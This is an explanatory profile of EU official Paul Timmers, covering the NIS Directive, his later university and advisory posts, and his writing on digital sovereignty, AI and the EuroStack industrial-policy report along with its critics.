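The original eIDAS law let each country decide whether to notify a system. Regulation 2024/1183 has since amended it to require every member state to offer its citizens and residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app for proving who they are and storing documents such as diplomas. Using it is voluntary, but some private companies, including banks and the largest online platforms, must accept it when they require customers to identify themselves.

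### The NIS Directive

In cybersecurity, the starting point was a gap in the law. Telecommunications companies had to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and anyone who held personal data had to protect it. But if a computer failure at a power company caused a blackout without exposing personal data, the company did not have to report it to any authority. This example comes from the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013).

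The Commission argued that the voluntary approach had failed. Some countries were much better prepared than others, and only a well-prepared minority cooperated, because they did not trust the rest. Since networks cross borders, a poorly prepared country also put its neighbours at risk. The Commission considered carrying on as before, or giving companies duties while governments acted voluntarily, but chose binding rules for everyone.

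It could point to some support in a public consultation, where 66% of respondents favoured in principle a duty to manage risks and 63% expected no significant extra cost from doing so. But there were only 160 responses, from people and organisations that had chosen to take part, so the figures are weak evidence of opinion across European business as a whole.

The proposal had three parts. Each country would need a cybersecurity strategy, a competent authority and an emergency response team. The national authorities would share warnings and respond together. Operators in energy, transport, banking and health, as well as public administrations and Internet companies such as social networks, would have to manage their risks and report serious incidents. For this last part, the Commission borrowed from the telecommunications framework, the law Timmers had worked on in Liikanen's cabinet. A 2009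 revision had added security duties to that law.

Governments and Parliament took more than three years to agree on the directive. Timmers mentioned in May 2014 that negotiations were under way. The Council of the EU's *Network and information security* (2015) reports that the Council and Parliament settled the main principles in June 2015, at their fourth three-way meeting with the Commission. Governments would use criteria in the directive to decide which operators were essential, and digital platforms would get separate treatment. The Council and Parliament agreed on the full text in December, and Parliament gave its final approval in July 2016. Countries had until May 2018 to write the directive into national law.

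The adopted version was narrower than the Commission's proposal. Essential operators in energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure had to take suitable security measures and report incidents that significantly affected their services. Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services had similar duties but lighter supervision. The adopted version no longer covered social networks or most public administrations.

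Timmers is more firmly connected with this directive than with eIDAS. The trust and security unit belonged to his directorate from the start of the new structure, and he took an executive course in cybersecurity at Harvard in 2014, midway through the negotiations. DG CONNECT's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2016) shows that after another reorganisation in July 2016, a unit in the same directorate was responsible for implementing the directive. Still, the Commission as a whole made the proposal, alongside a joint strategy with the EU's foreign policy chief. Other institutions then rewrote the proposal, and no particular provision can be traced to Timmers.

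Timmers did explain why he cared about standards for managing risk. If companies describe their precautions in the same way, he told Alt and Zimmermann, an insurer can compare them and price the risk. A common procedure could therefore create a market in cyber insurance, though in 2014 this was still a prediction. This is the same argument as the one from Chapel Hill, that regulation can be the start of a business model.

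The NIS Directive lasted until October 2024, when its replacement, NIS2, took full effect. Parliament and the Council had adopted NIS2 in December 2022. Under the old directive, governments decided which operators were essential, and their decisions varied widely. NIS2 covers most medium-sized and large organisations in a longer list of sectors, and gives them 24 hours to send a first warning of a serious incident. It also covers social networks and central government, which the Commission had wanted to include in 2013. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify NIS2.

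### Departure

The sources also differ on whether Timmers left in 2016 or 2017. His successor was Despina Spanou, a lawyer who had been director for consumer affairs in the Commission's justice department until 2017, according to Bruegel's *Despina Spanou*. Her portfolio, much like his, covered cybersecurity, digital privacy, health, eGovernment, electronic identification and connected cities. Her arrival does not establish when he left. Since he dates his advisory and academic work from 2017, he most likely left around the end of 2016.

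## University posts, advisory work and writing since 2017

After leaving the Commission, Timmers combined university posts with advisory work and his own company. Conference and think-tank biographies often list posts he has since given up, so the institutions' own pages are more reliable where they exist.

### University posts

| University | Title | Dates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Department of Politics and International Relations | Visiting research fellow | From 2017 or 2018 | Ended |
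| Oxford Internet Institute | Research associate | February 2021 – February 2025 | Ended |
| Rijeka | Visiting professor | From 2017 | Uncertain |
| European University Cyprus | Adjunct professor, cybersecurity | By 2022 | Probably current |
| KU Leuven | Visiting professor or professor | By 2023 | Probably current |

Timmers's first university post in this period was a visiting fellowship at Oxford. His CV places it at the politics department's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs and dates it to 2017, whereas RUSI gives 2018. The department called him a "Centre Visiting Research Fellow" when it announced his paper *The European Union's Cybersecurity Industrial Policy*.

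The Oxford Internet Institute now lists Timmers as a "Former Research Associate", but the biography on the same page still describes him as a current research associate. The think tank CERRE has nearly the same outdated text. TU Wien's page names Oxford at the top but describes him below as a former associate.

European University Cyprus lists Timmers as Adjunct Professor, Cybersecurity, in its School of Sciences. Most biographies shorten this to "professor", though adjuncts are usually outside a university's permanent staff. He also became chief scientist of CYBER.CERIDES there in 2020. The university's page dates his post at Rijeka, in Croatia, from 2017 to "now", but its list of his publications stops in 2020, so the page may be several years out of date. The RUSI and TU Wien biographies don't mention Rijeka.

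Timmers probably took up his KU Leuven post between September 2022, when he listed only Oxford and Cyprus on his lecture slides, and July 2023, when he listed Leuven too. The e-Governance Conference called him a professor there in 2024, but a podcast page from 2025 lists him as a "visiting professor", and The Parliament Magazine called him a professor again for an event in February 2026. A promotion would not explain why he was already called a professor in 2024, so the people writing his biographies are probably using the title loosely.

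### Advisory and business roles

Timmers became a senior adviser to the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, in 2017 according to his CV and in 2018 according to the Cyprus page. RUSI, in a biography from 2025 or later, lists that role as current and also calls him a senior adviser to CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe. In early December 2026, however, CERRE listed him as a research fellow. It credits him with a report on digital industrial policy in 2022 and two in 2024, on telecommunications rules and digital supply chains.

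Sources disagree about when Timmers chaired the supervisory board of the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that helps governments to digitise. RUSI gives the dates as 2019 to 2025, but the academy announced in 2019 that he was joining the board as a member from 3 June, and named Siim Raie as chairman. According to the academy's conference page, Timmers has been chairman since 2022. RUSI probably included his years as an ordinary member in his time as chairman.

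He also sits on the advisory board of RUSI Europe, part of the British defence and security think tank RUSI, and on the advisory council of the Common Good Cyber Fund. Only TU Wien's biography lists his membership of the advisory council of the Dutch National Digitalisation Strategy. He had already worked for the Dutch government in 2020, on two research projects about digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy. His earlier advisory work, including his role as chief adviser to EIT Health, a European health innovation network, ended in 2020.

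TU Wien describes Timmers as chief executive of iivii BV and a partner at "WeltWertR", probably a misprint of "WeltWert®", the form used in his publications. The biographies don't describe what either firm does. He also uses his iivii title in public debate, for example as a signatory of AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter* on defending digital sovereignty.

### From cybersecurity to sovereignty

*The European Union's cybersecurity industrial policy* (Timmers, 2018) examines what the EU had done to improve cybersecurity and strengthen the companies that sell it, and what effects this had. The article appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* and followed a research project for Berkeley on the same subject. Timmers concluded that the EU had managed a clear policy and even, to a degree, a joint industrial policy, although member states have very different interests and the EU has little say over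 national security. His assessment is informed, but it is an insider's view, because he had run much of that policy until about two years earlier.

Timmers then wrote mainly about sovereignty. Of the seven works that European University Cyprus lists for 2019 and 2020, five have "sovereignty" or "strategic autonomy" in the title. In one of these, a 2019 commentary for the journal *Minds and Machines*, he brings AI into the argument.

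In the commentary, Timmers described strategic autonomy as the means to achieve sovereignty. He defined it as the ability "to decide and act upon essential aspects of one's longer-term future". A state can pursue it by managing risks, by relying on trusted partners, or by treating some technology as a common good of all countries. He thought acting alone was feasible at most for the United States and China, and would be inefficient even for them.

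He then asked how AI affects each approach. Risk management depends on AI because only software can reduce billions of sensor readings to a handful of cases for a response team to examine. But this involves constant monitoring of employees and citizens, and operators may trust a system that can't explain its conclusions. Managing risk also means accepting some of it. If a system shuts down part of the electricity grid to stop an attack, it also determines who loses power, possibly before any official has time to intervene. Timmers pointed out that the NIS Directive, which his directorate had handled, assumes slow human decisions. He wanted lawmakers to work out how to adapt such rules when the human is in practice "out of the loop".

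The partnership approach led Timmers to the idea of "strategic ethics". An expert group had just given the Commission guidelines for ethical AI, and he expected adherence to them to become an issue in choosing partners. He compared this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Europeans regard as protecting a human right and some other governments regard as a trade barrier. He argued that the EU should expect others to see its AI ethics as trade politics too.

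How far he wanted to go is unclear. In the abstract he lists the strategic use of ethics among his policy recommendations and warns that it may be controversial. In the commentary he asks only for a debate about it, then says the wisest route is to make the guidelines international. The milder version is easier to defend, because a government that openly uses ethics as a bargaining tool confirms what its critics suspect and makes the ethics less persuasive.

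He modelled the common-good approach on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He suggested protecting the Internet's domain name system in the same way and investing in open-source AI, so that states could save their limited resources for matters they cannot share, such as defence. He admitted that the necessary international institutions did not exist and that a powerful state might quietly capture them if they did. The ozone comparison is also imperfect, because many countries hope to gain an advantage from AI, while none gained much of one from damaging the ozone layer.

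### Lectures on AI and the state

Timmers developed these ideas in lectures at TU Wien. In *Sovereignty* (Timmers, 2022), he summarised strategic autonomy as "C3", for control, capabilities and capacities. He warned against believing that it means self-sufficiency or that "we can have it all". He called the EU Chips Act, a programme to expand European chip production, the most comprehensive attempt at strategic autonomy so far, but thought Europe could not manage it alone and had to work at least with the Americans.

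*Geopolitical AI* (Timmers, 2023), a short talk from July, is about how states use AI as a weapon without building AI weapons. Timmers took the idea from the political scientists Daniel Drezner, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. When a network has a few central points, a state with authority over one of them can watch what passes through it (a "panopticon") or cut others off (a "choke point"), as with export controls on AI. The AI network includes data, computing power, algorithms and skilled people. Timmers called the threat to democracy highly probable, serious and neglected, because such measures are hard to put under democratic control.

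He combined this with the economist Dani Rodrik's trilemma, which holds that a country can have any two of democracy, sovereignty and globalisation, but not all three. One of his examples was TikTok, a global app that many citizens want to use but their governments regard as a risk. A government that blocks it protects sovereignty against those citizens' wishes, and one that allows it gives up some control. Timmers proposed research into decentralised AI that is harder to use as a weapon, and an "International Panel on AI & Democracy" that would learn from bodies such as CERN and the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. He conceded that these bodies were not models of inclusive democracy. They also have no power over the states that control the central points, so it is hard to see how such a panel would resolve the trilemma.

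That September, in *Impact of AI on State and Government* (Timmers, 2023), he divided the subject into a state's legitimacy with its own citizens and its position among other states. His examples for legitimacy were governments that used software to identify children at risk in Britain, classify jobseekers in Austria and detect child benefit fraud in the Netherlands. Twenty years earlier, as head of the eGovernment unit, he had worried mainly that people gained too little from digital services. By 2023 he was also asking whether such services could damage people's trust in the state.

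For the second, he listed measures a government can use to build an AI industry, including standards, public purchasing, investment, part-ownership and export controls. Most of these measures reappeared two years later as a programme for Europe.

### The EuroStack report

*EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) proposed that Europe build its own capacity in every layer of digital technology. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the report and published it in February 2025. The economist Francesca Bria, who had coined the name in 2023, led the work. The recommendations show Timmers's influence, as they aim at "capabilities, capacities, and control", the C3 from his 2022 lecture.

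A "stack" is a set of technologies in which each layer depends on those below. The report describes seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud computing, software, and finally data and AI. A European AI company that rents American computers running on American chips is therefore only partly European. According to the report, Europe imports over 80% of its digital technology. Three American companies have almost 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has 2%.

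Bria and colleagues want public bodies to buy European by default and make exceptions only after assessing the risks to strategic autonomy. By 2030, they want half of public spending on cloud services to go to EU-based providers, and half of the processors in critical infrastructure, defence and public administration to be European-made. The chip target is especially ambitious because Europe makes few of these advanced processors. Europe also uses about 20% of the world's chips and makes 9%, so it would meet less than half of its own demand even if it kept every chip it made.

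On AI, the report recommends joining up Europe's supercomputers, cloud services, chips and data. It favours federated training, in which hospitals, for example, each train a model on their own patients' records and share only the adjustments to the model, so the records never leave the hospital. An open marketplace would offer the resulting tools to small companies and public institutions. Public banks and funds would take stakes in promising AI companies to prevent foreign takeovers like those of the British companies DeepMind and ARM.

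The plan calls for €300 billion of investment over ten years. A European Sovereign Tech Fund would start with €10 billion for demonstration projects chosen by open competition, and grow to €150 billion after five years. The money would come from member states, the European Investment Bank and private investors. Timmers has said that public money will attract private money, without saying how much. The plan depends on the private share, because political support for €30 billion a year would be much harder to win if governments had to pay most of it.

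### Is it affordable?

ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that generally favours free trade, called the "Buy European" approach "economically unviable, strategically self-defeating, and technologically counterproductive". It estimates that the EU trails the United States by $1.36 trillion in investment in information technology and cloud-related sectors. The €300 billion would cover only about a quarter of that, and American companies would keep investing in the meantime. If European suppliers didn't catch up, public bodies and businesses that had to use them would get worse tools, and Europe could fall further behind.

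The report's main answer is that complete self-sufficiency is "neither feasible nor desirable". Europe would therefore not need to match American spending in every area. In Plantera's *EuroStack is Europe's bid for digital strategic autonomy*, a 2025 article and podcast for the e-Governance Academy, Timmers said the plan was "not protectionism" and that Europe should deal with its critical dependencies. Drawing on Rodrik again, he wanted to give new industries room to grow and expose them to competition when they were ready.

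Others have defended the idea more combatively. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Debunking EuroStack Myths* rejects another estimate, of over €5 trillion, because a technology lobby group reached it by adding up the past spending of six American giants. The alliance's head contributed to the report. In *Fact from Fiction*, Fermigier (2025) cites the estimated €264 billion that European businesses pay American cloud and software providers every year. He belongs to the EuroStack Initiative, a separate group with wide industry support that published its own paper a month before the Bertelsmann report.

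These replies deal well with the charge that Europe would have to copy everything. They are weaker on what a hospital or ministry loses by having to buy the second-best product, and on who decides when an industry is "ready", given that protected companies rarely choose to face competition. In *Moderne synergetische Industriepolitik und der EuroStack* (2025), Timmers and his WeltWert colleagues Oldenburg and Serentschy describe how trade barriers left some Latin American countries with outdated car industries in the 1970s and 1980s, and how public investment failed to save British steel.

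The three authors think modern industrial policy can do better by combining instruments, for example by funding research and guaranteeing a public customer for the result. But they also write that EuroStack still has to prove that such combinations work, and that governments must measure their strategic autonomy to find out. This answer is more candid than the report's, though it means Europe would have to commit much of the money before knowing whether the combinations work.

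### On AI in 2025 and 2026

Timmers's statements on AI in 2025 mostly concern the technology it depends on. He told Plantera that 70% of AI language models were American, 20% Chinese and only 5% European, but that "you can't just focus on AI" and forget about chips and cloud platforms. He wants Europe to rely less on foreign models by 2030. He also wants governments and companies to consider sovereignty in every decision, which would be much harder to measure. The number of models is a poor measure of dependence, because one widely used model can matter more than fifty others.

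In the German article, Timmers, Oldenburg and Serentschy argue that the structure of a technology determines who can use it as a weapon. AI needs so much capital, talent and energy that it favours great powers, while the shared core of the Internet is much harder for any one state to exploit. This is the network argument from 2023 with a practical recommendation added. European telecommunications companies were planning "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that would run on chips from the American company Nvidia. Timmers and his co-authors recommend that these companies also invest in European chip projects, so that they have another supplier later.

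His view of the United States had also changed. In 2022 he saw it as the partner Europe could not do without. The 2025 article lists American controls on AI chips and President Trump's threat of tariffs against Spain, alongside China's trade sanctions on Lithuania, as examples of economic pressure. It still leaves room for international cooperation, but says Europe must have something of its own to contribute.

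There is less public material on Timmers's AI work from 2026. The Parliament Magazine lists him as a speaker for its event on technological sovereignty on 26 February, but does not report what he said. The same month, Bria (2026), in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, presented EuroStack as a basis for cooperation with the Global South and called for treating AI, data and computing power as global public goods. Her position is close to the third approach in Timmers's 2019 commentary, although she was writing on her own behalf.

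EU policy has meanwhile moved towards the subjects of the report. Around the start of June 2026, the Commission presented a package on chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *Weekly #265 'Tech Liberation Day'* (2026). The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to reduce dependence on foreign providers. Researchers quoted in the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) doubt that it will, and worry about the rapid expansion of data centres.
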